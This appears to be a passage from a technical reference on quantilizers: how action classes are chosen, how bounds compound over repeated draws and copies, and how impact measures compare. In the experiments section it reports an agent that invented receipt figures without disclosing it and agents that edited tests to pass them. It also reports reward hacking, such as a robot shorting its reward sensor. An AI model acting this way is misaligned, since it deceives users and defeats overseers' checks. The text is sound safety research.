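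Counting n emails as the same as n + 1, for every n, brings back the single class "some email". The rule seems reasonable because nobody would notice if a seminar invitation went to 51 people instead of 50. But equivalence is transitive, so if one email counts as the same as two, and two as the same as three, then one counts as the same as three. Continuing this way makes one email the same as 10,000.

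If a partition by number of emails puts 1 and 10,000 in different classes, it must also separate some number from the next one up, and so treat two almost identical actions as different.

Philosophers know this problem as the sorites paradox, traditionally credited to Eubulides of Miletus in the fourth century BC. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, yet 10,000 grains can make one. The psychologist Duncan Luce gave a related example in 1956. Someone who likes coffee with one cube of sugar but not with five tastes 401 cups, which go from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. They can't tell any cup from the next but can easily tell the first from the last. "Tastes the same as" is therefore not transitive and, like "posted within an hour of each other", can't define classes.

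Software that builds classes from similarity can have the same problem. Suppose it counts two batches of emails as similar if the larger is at most 10% bigger, and puts two batches in the same class if a chain of similar batches connects them. From 10 emails upwards, adding one email makes a batch at most 10% bigger, so all batches from 10 to 10,000 end up in one class. If the machine could send only 5, 50, 500 or 10,000 emails, no chain would connect 500 to 10,000. An upgrade that let it send the numbers in between would create a chain, and so permit the largest batch.

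Philosophers disagree about whether a heap has a sharp boundary, but designers can choose one without solving the paradox, much as legislators choose a speed limit. But if utility rises with the number of emails, a selection rule that maximizes utility will always pick the largest number the boundary allows.

### Classes by factor of ten

Suppose the designers of the seminar machine sort batches into classes of 1–9 emails, 10–99, 100–999 and so on, with a separate class for no emails. People's batches of 5, 50 and 500 fall in different classes. With q = 0.1, the machine draws the 100–999 class with probability 0.2 and sends 999 emails, or draws the 10–99 class with probability 0.8 and sends 99. The table compares this partition with wider and narrower ones.

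| Classes | Largest batch sent | Average sent | L | Limit on hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number | 500 | 140 | 1 | 220 |
| By factor of 2 (1, 2–3, 4–7, ...) | 511 | 153 | 1.4 | 308 |
| By factor of 10 | 999 | 279 | 2 | 440 |
| By factor of 100 (1–99, 100–9,999, ...) | 9,999 | 2,079 | 20 | 4,400 |

The factor of ten works fairly well here. If every email does the same harm, the cost ratio for these classes is below 10, because nobody can send ten times as many emails as somebody else in the same class.

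But the result depends heavily on which classes people's batches fall into. If the 2% of people who send 500 emails sent 999 instead, the machine would still average 279. If they sent 1,000, they would be in the next class up, so the machine could send 9,999 and would average 2,079, more than seven times as many.

One remedy is to choose in advance one action to represent each class. Robot learning has a similar procedure for movements that vary continuously. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) defines a rule that assigns every possible action to one of a finite set of representatives. Each representative gets the expert's total probability for the actions assigned to it. If the seminar designers chose 5, 50 and 500 as representatives, the machine would average 140 again.

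Another remedy adapts an idea from the philosopher Kit Fine, who argued in 1975 that a vague statement is true if every reasonable way of drawing the line makes it true. Designers could let the machine send a given number of emails only if every reasonable placement of the cuts permits it. A factor-of-ten class could start at 501 instead of 100, and then no human batch would share a class with 501 or 999. This rule limits the machine to 500 emails and lowers its average from 279 to 179. Designers could also replace classes with a graded distance, which has no cuts.

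### Ten thousand ordinary messages

A partition that describes one message at a time can also permit 10,000 emails, even if it contains no error about numbers. Such a partition would have permitted the AI Village agents' hundreds of thank-you notes.

Suppose the seminar machine decides after each email whether to send another or stop, and quantilizes each decision separately. People who send any emails send 27.5 on average, so after each email they send another 96.4% of the time. Another email fills more seats, so "send another" ranks above "stop". With q = 0.1, the top tenth of the distribution consists entirely of "send another", so the machine keeps going until it reaches 10,000. The same would happen even with q = 0.96.

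A campaign is all the emails sent for one seminar. At each decision, the machine is only about 4% more likely than people to continue. But someone who continued at random 96.4% of the time would reach 10,000 emails in only about one in 10¹⁶¹ campaigns.

The general limit follows from multiplying the limits for single draws. Given what has happened so far, a quantilizer takes each action at most 1/q times as often as people do. For a sequence of n actions,

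Q(a₁, ..., aₙ) ≤ (1/q)ⁿ · D(a₁, ..., aₙ).

In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) obtain a bound of the same form for a "student" model that learns to imitate a "teacher". If the student is at most e^G times as likely as the teacher to take any single action, it is at most e^(HG) times as likely to produce any sequence of H steps. The surroundings respond to the same actions in the same way for both models, so the probabilities of those responses cancel in the ratio. Liu and colleagues warn that a guarantee that doesn't mention the number of steps may still depend on it through this factor.

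The sequence limit is sometimes exact. Suppose an office sends ten announcements a day, each to its own staff or to the whole university. People choose the whole university half the time, independently for each announcement, so they choose it for all ten on an average of one day in 1,024. If reaching more people scores higher, a machine with q = 0.5 chooses the whole university for all ten every day. That is 1,024 times as often as people do, which is exactly the limit of (1/0.5)¹⁰. With q = 0.1, the limit for ten draws would be ten billion.

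This weakness was known from the start: MIRI reported in 2015 that Taylor had shown ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games.

Raising q for each draw would restore the overall limit but remove almost all the benefit. To keep any sequence of 10,000 draws within ten times its human probability, each draw needs a q of about 0.9998. A seminar machine that had started sending emails would then send 27.7 on average, compared with 27.5 for people.

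Designers could instead add the running total to the description, so that sending a sixth email and sending a 501st are different actions. The machine then has to stop at 500, because nobody in the human record sends a 501st, but it sends 500 every time, which is 50 times as often as people do. A quarter of the people who send 5 emails go on to send more, and a tenth of those who reach 50 go on to 500. Neither share is below q = 0.1, so the machine continues at both points. A machine that draws whole campaigns sends 500 only 20% of the time.

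### Costs that add up and costs that jump

The danger of repeated draws depends on how the harm from separate actions combines. Suppose each announcement to the whole university does one unit of hidden harm. Or suppose single announcements do none, but ten in one day overload the mail server and do 1,024 units. The table shows the expected harm per day with q = 0.5. In the last column, the machine ranks whole days by how many announcements go to the whole university and draws one day from the top half.

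| Hidden cost | People | Ten separate draws | One draw for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per university-wide announcement | 5 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 1,024 units if all ten are university-wide | 1 | 1,024 | 2 |

When the harm from each email simply adds up, ten separate draws stay within the usual limit of 1/q, or twice the human average. When harm jumps at a threshold, the same draws do 1,024 times as much harm as people, while a single draw for the whole day stays within twice the human average. Harm can also level off. Someone who has already blocked the sender is no more annoyed by the next ten emails, so repetition does less harm than a simple sum would give.

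Even when harms add up, the limit applies to the harm per decision, so it protects people only if the machine makes about as many decisions as a person does. If each email does one unit of harm, 10,000 emails do about 455 times as much harm as the 22 that a person sends on average, even though no single email is worse than a person's.

### Matching whole campaigns

The obvious response is to treat a whole campaign as one action. Carey does this in tasks with many steps, where an "action" is the agent's complete policy (its rule for what to do in every situation) and the utility function scores the whole episode. The quantilizer then draws only once, so the ordinary limit of 1/q applies to everything it does in that episode.

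This leaves designers with far fewer examples. Carey had 901 demonstrations of a driving task, 3,835 of a hopping robot and 380 of a pinball game. The top 1% of each set contains about 9, 38 and 4 demonstrations. In the announcement example, 1,000 recorded days provide 10,000 choices, or about 5,000 for each of the two options. But ten choices can form 1,024 different sequences, so the record has fewer than one day per sequence on average. About 38% of future human days would follow a sequence missing from the record.

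Recording only the number of university-wide announcements reduces the 1,024 sequences to 11 classes. Most of the classes become easy to estimate, but ten announcements sent in one minute fall into the same class as ten spread over a day, even though the server may survive only the second. The choice between coarse and fine classes therefore also arises for whole campaigns.

Drawing whole courses of action also gives less protection when nobody knows how often people take them. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) consider agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. If there are many ways to get in and out of the shower, most high-scoring policies may include standing in it, and a robot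 that chose among those policies at random would then usually still end up there.

Everitt and colleagues propose choosing among policies that get their reward from different situations, though they say the general version of their method is unsuitable for practical use. Their objection matters less if designers know the human distribution, because the limit of 1/q then covers all versions of a harmful step together, however many exist. If designers instead weight all possible campaigns equally, most of the weight can fall on campaigns that contain the harmful step, because there are so many of them.

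Designers also have to decide where a campaign ends. A machine that publicises a seminar every week makes about 50 draws a year, even if each draw covers a whole campaign. Treating a year as one action would replace those draws with a single one, but a department of 20 people would then supply only 20 demonstrations a year. The machine might also run for longer than anybody has done the job, in which case no human demonstration would cover its whole run.

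Cohen and colleagues show why it matters that the limit covers the agent's whole lifetime. Even an ideal imitator must assign some probability to people behaving as usual until some simple event that has never happened before, and then starting to maximize the agent's utility function. Once such an event occurs, such as the address book passing 10,000 names, the agent can start maximizing too, and this adds only a fixed number of bits to its divergence from the imitator, however long it continues.

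Suppose the switch requires 1,000 bits of selection. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer that draws once for its whole lifetime can apply only 3.3 bits, so it is extremely unlikely to make the switch. One that draws again at every step could apply 1,000 bits in about 300 steps.

There is still a serious argument for matching single steps, because many of the tasks people most want machines to do have no complete human demonstrations. No recorded course of human research ends in a general cure for cancer, so a machine that may only repeat whole human courses of action can't produce one. A machine that matches people step by step might combine ordinary experiments into a discovery. But the same freedom to combine ordinary steps in new ways lets the seminar machine reach 10,000 emails, and the limit on each step doesn't separate good combinations from bad ones.

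### Copies that act at the same time

Software can run in many copies, so even a limit on whole campaigns may not cover everything that reaches the mail server. The seminar machine with exact-number classes sends 140 emails on average. If 72 copies each publicise one seminar, they send about 10,000 emails in total, although no copy ever sends more than 500.

If harm simply adds up, this stays within the ordinary limit. Seventy-two people would send about 1,600 emails, so the copies do 6.4 times as much harm, and the limit with q = 0.1 is ten times. The server may still fail, because its load depends on the total. Suppose it fails if it receives more than 15,000 emails in an hour, and all the copies send theirs in the same hour. If the copies draw independently, the total exceeds 15,000 well under 1% of the time. If they all use the same random number, they all send 500 emails 20% of the time,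 for a total of 36,000. The average total and the behaviour of each copy viewed alone are the same in both cases.

Designers who want to limit the total therefore have to treat the copies as one agent. They can compare the copies' joint behaviour with what the whole department does in the same hour, and make a single draw that sets the number of emails for every copy. This requires records of the department as a group, which are even scarcer than records of individual campaigns. It also requires knowing about all the copies. A department can count its own, but if other departments run the same software, only the operator of the shared mail server can see the total.

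## What experiments show about coarse and fine matching

No published experiment seems to have changed only a quantilizer's partition and measured the resulting harm. The nearest evidence comes from two kinds of research. Studies comparing how people and software agents do the same office work bear mainly on the matched share, m. Simulations that keep a learning program close to a trusted pattern of behaviour bear more on hidden cost.

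### Office work, step by step

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, gave professionals and AI agents 16 work tasks, such as checking attendance records, writing a financial report and designing a logo. Three freelancers did each task with whatever tools they liked, which produced 48 human records. Four agents did every task, which produced 64 more. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands running on different language models.

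The raw records were clicks, key presses, commands and screenshots. Software cut each record wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model then merged neighbouring pieces that belonged together, described each merged piece in words (such as "apply formatting to data sheet"), and grouped the pieces into larger steps. To compare a person with an agent, a language model paired the steps that did the same thing, and the researchers corrected the pairs by hand.

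Of these larger steps, 83.0% matched, and the matched steps came in the same order 99.8% of the time. The 83.0% is an average over five kinds of work, with rates from 72.1% for design to 90.0% for engineering. Over all pairs of human and agent records, including agents that got stuck partway, the match rate was about 75%, compared with 83.5% between two people.

Agents and people matched much less at the level of smaller steps. Within the larger steps that matched, the agents matched 34.9% of the smaller steps if the person had used a program, and only 7.1% otherwise. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even slides and logos, while people mostly worked with menus and a mouse. When a person tidies a table in Excel and an agent tidies it with a script, both are cleaning the data, but almost none of their smaller steps match.

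These percentages describe what the agents did, but m depends on what a machine could do, so they are not values of m. An agent that chose to write a script might also have managed the menus, although Wang and colleagues saw agents struggle with them. Whole jobs can also match much less often than single steps. If each step of a ten-step job matched independently with probability 0.83, all ten would match only about 16% of the time, which matters for a quantilizer that draws whole jobs.

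On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time than people, so a class defined only by the step would include very different speeds. They also took 96.4% fewer actions, but this figure is weak evidence because the recordings could count typing a short phrase as one human action and typing an entire file as one agent action. In *UI-CUBE* (2025), agents that operated software through the screen needed 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks. As with AlphaStar's actions per minute, these comparisons depend on what counts as one action.

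### Invented data under an ordinary label

One task, which people found trivial, was to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. An agent that could not read the images made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without disclosing that it had done so. Such a step could still be described as writing a script to "extract data from 5 receipts just viewed". Wang and colleagues note that these descriptions often just restated the user's instruction.

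A quantilizer that used these descriptions as its classes could invent the data, because invented data would fall in the same class as the data people extract from receipts. If people get one figure in a hundred wrong, the agent invents every figure, and each wrong figure does equal harm, then L is 100. A finer description could record whether the figures agree with the receipts, but someone would have to read the receipts to check, which is the task the agent was meant to do.

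Describing the work in more detail did help in one case. When Wang and colleagues gave the agent a description of how a person had done the task, it looked at the bills one by one and copied them correctly. A similar description did not help an agent that was stuck trying to find its files. That agent probably already knew what to do but lacked the ability to do it, which a description cannot supply.

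People who check an agent's work can run into the same problem. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants reviewed finished tasks, in some cases with a list of the agent's steps. In one task, the agent had accepted a fictional place in a CV as a real European location, and the list did little to help participants notice. In another, the agent read the existing reviews but did not use them to filter out old ones before updating a spreadsheet. "Read the existing reviews" would accurately describe both what the agent did and what a careful person does.

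The agents that Wang and colleagues tested averaged 47.3% for correct work, against 84.6% for people. The agents date from 2025, so these scores probably overstate how often current agents fail. With better agents, a class like "extracts the data" would hide less harm, but it would still allow an agent to make up data.

### Newer agents at four levels of description

More recently, *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked at the levels between a single click and a finished task. It analysed 30 computer tasks done by eight sighted people, eight blind people and an agent. The agent worked in two modes, one with ordinary screen access and one with a screen reader, the software blind users rely on.

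They described every record in four ways: by the input (a click or a key press), what that input did in the interface, the method it belonged to (such as "edit"), and the goal. They then scored similarity out of 100 by comparing how often the same short runs of labels occurred. The table shows the scores for the agent with ordinary access.

| Description | Agent and sighted people | Sighted people with one another |
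|---|---|---|
| Input | 42.8 | 86.2 |
| Method | 73.5 | 76.8 |
| Goal | 77.5 | 76.8 |

When behaviour was described by method or goal, the agent was about as similar to people as people were to each other. In a second test, the researchers had a program guess which of 18 sources (the 16 people and the two agent modes) had produced a record. It identified the agents correctly 83.3% of the time when the labels described what each input did, but only 20.0% of the time when they described methods. The agents' behaviour was the same in both cases, so the drop shows how much detail the method labels leave out.

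Some of the steps that agents skip could matter for safety. In 96.7% of its records, the agent with ordinary access ended on the same final goal as most people, but agents often left out steps that people took, such as correcting mistakes, looking for help and closing extra windows. The researchers counted 86 different goals among sighted people and 45 for the agent, partly because eight people contributed to the larger count. The agent also checked its work more often than sighted people did, so the omissions don't all suggest carelessness.

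The four descriptions can't all be ranked from fine to coarse, because the input and method descriptions each merge some actions that the other keeps apart. In the input description, for example, every ordinary key press is labelled "keypress", whether it types a letter or moves to the next button, while the method labels can separate these. Similarity between blind people and the agent with a screen reader fell from 88.7 for inputs to 70.7 for methods. This is consistent with the rule that a coarser partition matches at least as much human behaviour, since neither description is coarser than the other. Designers who move to a more abstract description can't assume that it permits everything the old one did.

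The labels also contain errors. A language model assigned the methods, and its choice matched a human annotator's for 79.5% of actions on average. Most disagreements were about where one method ended and the next began, which would be a serious problem if a machine's permitted actions depended on those boundaries.

### Penalising actions, or the situations they lead to

None of these comparisons measured the harm caused by overlooking a difference. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) measured hidden harm using simulations in which they knew the true goal and gave a learning program a flawed version of it.

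In the traffic simulation, self-driving cars join a motorway among human drivers. The program earns reward for a high average speed, while the true goal is short journeys. With no other constraint, it permanently stops a car on the slip road, so motorway traffic stays fast but the cars stuck behind the stopped car never arrive. In the pandemic simulation, the program sets the level of lockdown, and its reward leaves out the political downsides of some decisions. In the glucose simulation, it gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and its reward prioritizes the price of insulin over the patient's health.

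Laidlaw and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the program strayed from a base policy, a trusted rule for what to do in each situation. They tried three versions of the penalty:

- a penalty on actions, which compares the choices that the program and the base policy make in the situations the program meets;
- a penalty on states, which compares how often each of them reaches a given situation, such as a particular glucose level;
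- a penalty on states and actions together, which compares how often each combination occurs.

The table gives the median score on the true goal over five training runs, using the best strength for each penalty. All scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. Glucose and traffic scores are in thousands.

| Penalty on | Glucose | Traffic | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 |
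| Actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 |
| States | −54.7 | −2.18 | −10.68 |
| States and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 |
| (Base policy itself) | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 |

Comparing states alone is coarser than comparing states and actions, because it puts all the actions the program might take in a given situation into one class. The coarser comparison did better in the pandemic task, but in the traffic task it did much worse and barely improved on the base policy.

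These penalties used the χ² divergence, which averages how many times more often the program does something than the base policy does. With the KL divergence instead, comparing states alone again did better in the pandemic task (−10.24 against −11.73). In the traffic task the medians were close, at −1.34 and −1.25, but the standard deviation was 22.6 for the runs that compared states alone and 0.06 for the others, so some of the states-only runs must have done very badly.

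Neither level of detail was best everywhere, and part of the reason may be what the true goal depends on. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true score for the finer comparison. The same proof covers comparing states alone only if the rewards depend only on the state. If some harm comes from the action itself, a program can reach familiar states through harmful actions.

### Small differences in action, large differences in outcome

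Penalising only actions did not improve on the base policy in either the glucose or the pandemic task. In the glucose task, the program saved money by giving slightly less insulin than the base policy would. Each dose looked almost normal, but the shortfalls added up until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range.

Small differences in two controllers' choices at each step can add up to a large difference in outcomes. Suppose one controller has a 1% chance at each step of slipping into a bad state that it can't leave, and another has a 2% chance. After 100 steps, the first has slipped with probability 63% and the second with probability 87%. Making the difference smaller doesn't help if the task also gets longer. With chances of 0.1% and 0.2% over 1,000 steps, the final probabilities are almost the same as in the first example.

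Laidlaw and colleagues build a similar example to prove that, for almost any penalty on action choices, there is some environment in which a program can raise its penalised reward and still do worse than the base policy on the true goal. A quantilizer that draws each step separately has the same problem. With q = 0.5, it can double a 1% chance and stay within its limit, even if the partition describes each individual action perfectly.

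Even under a penalty, a program can keep the χ² divergence low and still take a few rare actions far more often than a quantilizer could, because the χ² divergence, like the KL divergence, measures only an average.

The researchers also chose the best strength for each penalty using the true score, which designers can't do when the harms are hidden. Penalty strength greatly affects the results. In traffic, the χ² penalty on states and actions scored −1.15 at its best strength and −54.35 at a quarter of that, nearly as bad as no penalty.

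The program and the base policy had the same actions available, so these experiments don't test matching between agents with different bodies. The base policies for driving and insulin came from standard models and controllers rather than recordings of people. The pandemic base policy came partly from strategies that real governments had used.

### Ranking whole games and copying single moves

Carey did test quantilizers on human demonstrations, in 2019, using three tasks with a deliberately flawed reward.

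| Task | Stated reward | True goal | What a maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being far to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill, short of the finish |
| Hopper, a simulated robot | Leaning forward | Stay up and travel far | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

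Carey's quantilizers ranked whole games by the stated reward and kept the top share q, but a neural network then learned to copy the players' individual moves in those games.

The quantilizers beat the maximizer on the true goal in all three tasks. In Hopper, only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation of all the games, and larger values of q brought little gain. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

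The quantilizers did best in a different game from the one the theory would have predicted. The cost bound applies only to Video Pinball, because it is the only one of the three games where the hidden effects can do harm but no good. The quantilizers also had few games to learn from, and Carey points out that their networks only approximated the distribution they were meant to follow.

Copying single moves also weakens the link between the games Carey ranked and the games the machine played. A network can follow the opening of one good game and the ending of another, producing a game that nobody played or ranked. In Hopper, it could even produce moves that no person could make. The players had keys that pushed each joint fully in one direction, fully in the other, or not at all. The network predicted a probability for each option and applied the average. If it gave 60% to one direction and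 40% to the other, the joint moved with a fifth of full force. If moves are partitioned by exact force, that move has no human counterpart, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, yet quantilizing worked best in Hopper.

### Copying longer stretches of movement

A machine can keep more of what people do by copying several moves at a time. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this with a simulated hand that opens a door, hammers a nail, twirls a pen or moves a ball. A neural network learned a limited set of short movement segments from 25 human demonstrations of each task, and it could adapt the segments to the hand's current position. A learning program then chose among the segments instead of controlling each joint directly at every moment.

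They added this to three existing learning methods. With the most successful, RLPD, similarity to human movement rose from 0.34 to 0.78, where 0 is random movement and 1 is human movement. Its average success rate fell from 68% to 52%, almost entirely because of two tasks, hammering (100% to 56%) and the pen (62% to 42%). The two weaker methods succeeded more often with human segments, by 25 and 9 percentage points. Human segments thus seem to help programs that have trouble finding a solution but lower the success rate of programs that can find one on their own.

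In the door task, RLPD without human segments opened the door 96% of the time, but it pressed the handle with the back of the hand and pulled without a proper grip. With human segments, it gripped and turned the handle instead, and succeeded 93% of the time. A partition based only on whether the door opened would put both ways of opening it in the same class. When 19 people watched pairs of videos and guessed which showed a human, they mistook RLPD with segments for the human 39% of the time and RLPD without them 24%.

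Guo and colleagues also varied the length of the segments from one move to nine. Average success was 25% with single moves and 52% with nine-move segments, although it did not rise steadily and results varied widely between tasks. Longer segments would also help a quantilizer by reducing the number of draws. With q = 0.5, drawing 90 moves nine at a time instead of one at a time lowers the limit on the whole sequence's probability from about 10²⁷ times its human probability to about a thousand times. Guo and colleagues did not test this, since their program had no limit on how often it could choose its highest-rated segment.

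Some evidence suggests that selecting at every step need not cause trouble in practice. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that draw several next moves from a language model and let a selector pick the one that seems to make the most progress. Out of 2,300 attempts that passed their tests, a judge found 17 that had cheated, for instance by editing the tests or copying a published solution. Cheating was not significantly more common with selection than without it. But the moves came from a model rather than people, and the judge looked only for cheating on the tests, so an agent that passed honestly but deleted somebody's files along the way would have counted as a success.

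## Choosing the classes without knowing the costs

Laidlaw and colleagues could measure hidden harm because they had written down the true goal of every simulation. People who design a quantilizer for real work cannot do this, which leads to an objection to the whole approach:

1. Designers use quantilizers because they cannot write down the hidden costs.
2. If people and the machine act differently, the guarantee carries over only when the machine's actions in each class cost about as much as the human actions.
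3. Checking this requires knowing the hidden costs.
4. Therefore, anyone who can choose the classes did not need a quantilizer.

On this view, designers who know the costs should add them to the utility function and maximize it, while designers who don't know them have no reason to trust their classes. *Embedded Agency* raises a similar doubt about where trusted distributions come from and how anyone can estimate the expected error.

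The argument assumes that the knowledge designers lack is the same knowledge they need for choosing classes. In fact, choosing classes takes less.

### Comparing costs without measuring them

A utility function needs a number for every harm. A quantilizer gets some of this information from how often people do things. Carey explains that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions, as long as the demonstrations show it. Nobody in the department has to say how bad an unwanted email is if the staff already send few of them.

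Demonstrations cannot show what happens when a machine gets the same result by a method that no demonstrator used. Designers have to judge that themselves, but they only need to compare the cost of the machine's method with the cost of the demonstrators' method, without knowing how large either is. For example, they can be fairly sure that ten friends will find an invitation equally annoying whether a person or a program sent it, even if they have no idea how annoying that is.

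The costs don't need to be nearly equal either. An upper limit on L is enough, although a high one reduces performance. If designers know only that L is at most 3, they can raise q from 0.1 to 0.3, which keeps the limit on expected cost at ten times the human average. In the seminar example, the machine would then send 65 emails on average instead of 140.

Nor does the comparison have to hold in every class. A quantilizer draws class c with probability at most p(c)/(qm), so

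expected hidden cost ≤ (1/(q·m)) · Σ p(c)κM(c).

When m is 1, the sum is the average cost of a machine that draws each class exactly as often as people do. Designers only have to limit this average. Suppose that whenever the machine sends no emails, it writes a log line that takes somebody 0.1 units of effort to delete. People who send no emails do no harm. L is then infinite, but the average rises only from 22 to 22.02, and the limit from 220 to 220.2.

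### Features without weights

The best reply to the objection is that designers need to know only which features the hidden cost depends on. Suppose it depends on the number of emails, f₁, and on the number that go to people who never asked for them, f₂:

κ(a) = w₁f₁(a) + w₂f₂(a)

The designers don't know the weights w₁ and w₂. If they define classes by the exact values of both features, every action in a class has the same hidden cost whatever the weights are, so L = 1. The same holds for any other cost function that depends only on these two features.

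When the cost is a weighted sum like this one and no weight is negative, an approximate match also limits L. If the machine's average for each feature is at most 1.2 times the human average in every class, L is at most 1.2, whatever the weights are. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* discusses Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's use of the same idea in 2004. They assumed that an expert's unknown reward was a weighted sum of known features, so their program could do as well as the expert without finding the true weights. Matching averages is not enough if harm jumps at a threshold, as in the example of the overloaded mail server.

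In practice, the department's staff may agree that unwanted emails are annoying but disagree about how many filled seats would justify one. Unlike a maximizer, a quantilizer can work without an answer, because the rarity of large batches in the human record already reflects how people make that trade-off.

### Features that people never vary

The reply needs a complete list of features, and the easiest to miss are those that don't vary between people. Suppose the department studies complaints about past seminars to find out what annoys recipients. It can learn that batch size matters, because people sent batches of different sizes. But they sent every batch at typing speed, so the complaints offer no evidence about whether sending a thousand emails a minute does any harm. The designers may not even think to record speed, since it was about the same in every campaign.

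*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains why such omissions are common. Designers build an agent for a task, so they can fairly easily anticipate what matters for completing it. They also have to specify everything that should stay the same, which is much harder.

Listing every feature recreates the problem with fine classes. Twenty yes-or-no features can produce over a million classes, and a thousand recorded campaigns could cover at most a thousand of them.

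Designers also cannot avoid judgements about value by choosing classes that are safe under any conceivable cost. Suppose a machine action produces some effect 2% of the time, and the human actions in its class produce it 1% of the time. If only that effect is harmful, L is 2. If the human actions never produce it, L is infinite. So L can be 1 for every conceivable cost only if the human and machine actions in each class produce every effect equally often.

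*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) proves a related result about programs that learn what their actions change. The paper's representation preserves every comparison between actions under every bounded reward and removes only a baseline that is the same for every action. In the seminar example, it could leave out the phase of the moon but not the typeface of the invitation.

Designers can still search for missing features by measuring how the machine differs from people, even without knowing how harmful any of the features are. They would soon find that it works faster, never gets tired and can run in many copies. They lose little by adding these features to the list, because a machine that exceeds people can hold back without lowering m. But they would also find thousands of other differences, such as the name of the program in each message's header, and somebody has to decide which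 of them are harmless.

The objection is therefore right that choosing classes takes some knowledge of the costs. But designers with this knowledge may still need a quantilizer, because they can know what a cost depends on without knowing how large it is.

### The same dilemma in impact measures

Researchers have faced the same dilemma with impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) compare the world where somebody turns an AI on with the world where nobody does. In full physical detail these worlds never match, because only one contains a running AI. They therefore describe each world by a list of variables and put two worlds in the same class if all the variables agree. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the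 Shanghai stock exchange's closing numbers. The AI's penalty is the largest change it makes to the probability of any class.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" suggests using millions or even billions of very different variables, so that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. This avoids having to work out which variables people care about. The paper's examples include the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Such variables might catch an attempt to take over the world, but they would not catch a seminar machine that sends 10,000 emails, because the emails would have no effect on Io and almost certainly none on the stock exchange. Catching smaller harms requires variables chosen for the purpose, such as the number of complaints.

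A quantilizer also couldn't use billions of variables, because every recorded campaign would then be in a separate class. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this problem because their AI estimates the probabilities itself and nobody has to measure the variables precisely.

A later review, *Low impact agency* (2023), restates their measure as a list of features and a way of comparing them. According to the review, designers should choose features that do not change when a low-impact agent is present. This requirement is sensible, but designers can apply it only if they already know which agents have a low impact.

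In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted to avoid choosing features in advance, because this often takes a lot of human input and is unlikely to work in complex environments. Their measure compares the situations an agent can still bring about with those it could bring about if it had done nothing. A room with two vases, each whole or broken, has four possible situations. Breaking one vase leaves two of them reachable, for a penalty of 1/2, and breaking both leaves only one, for a penalty of 3/4. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can restore the original situation, gives the same penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred.

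The number of situations an action puts out of reach still depends on how the designers describe the room. Suppose the description records whether one vase is whole and which of 100 places a scrap of paper is in. Burning the paper then puts 99% of the possible situations out of reach, while breaking the vase rules out only half. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people often care about some situations much more than others, and suggest learning suitable weights from human feedback.

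Victoria Krakovna later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. In an example by Armstrong that came up in the interview, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This is harmless if the water is ordinary but may matter if it is special, and you can't tell which from the spill alone. Krakovna said that human preferences could enter through the description of the world, the weights, or both. Krakovna was unsure whether this would be easier than learning human values in general, but thought that a separate penalty might make the agent's reward easier to interpret.

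Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases more of something harmless, such as oxygen. A quantilizer would have the same problem if its classes recorded the amount of waste but not the kind. Lindner and colleagues also warn that an advanced system may benefit from changing its own description of the world, in which case designers would lose control over how detailed that description is. For a quantilizer, this is a reason to keep the software that assigns classes separate from the machine that chooses actions.

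An impact measure compares the agent's actions with a baseline such as doing nothing, but that baseline does not show which changes people accept. Quantilizers have an advantage here because they use a record of human behaviour, which shows this for everything people actually do. Designers then have to judge only the differences between people and the machine. The quantilizer does not help with that judgement. Krakovna and colleagues note that quantilizing can help prevent side effects but does not provide a way to measure them.

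### A feature list with caps

Designers could try to choose the classes with limited knowledge of the costs in at least five ways. Paul Christiano proposed two of them: having people work through the machine's own controls, and "meeting halfway". The other three are original to this reference and based partly on work on impact measures and robot imitation.

The simplest way to choose the classes is to use a list of features with caps. For seminars, designers could define classes by the exact number of emails and whether the recipients asked for them. They could then take caps from the human record, such as 500 emails per campaign and two per minute.

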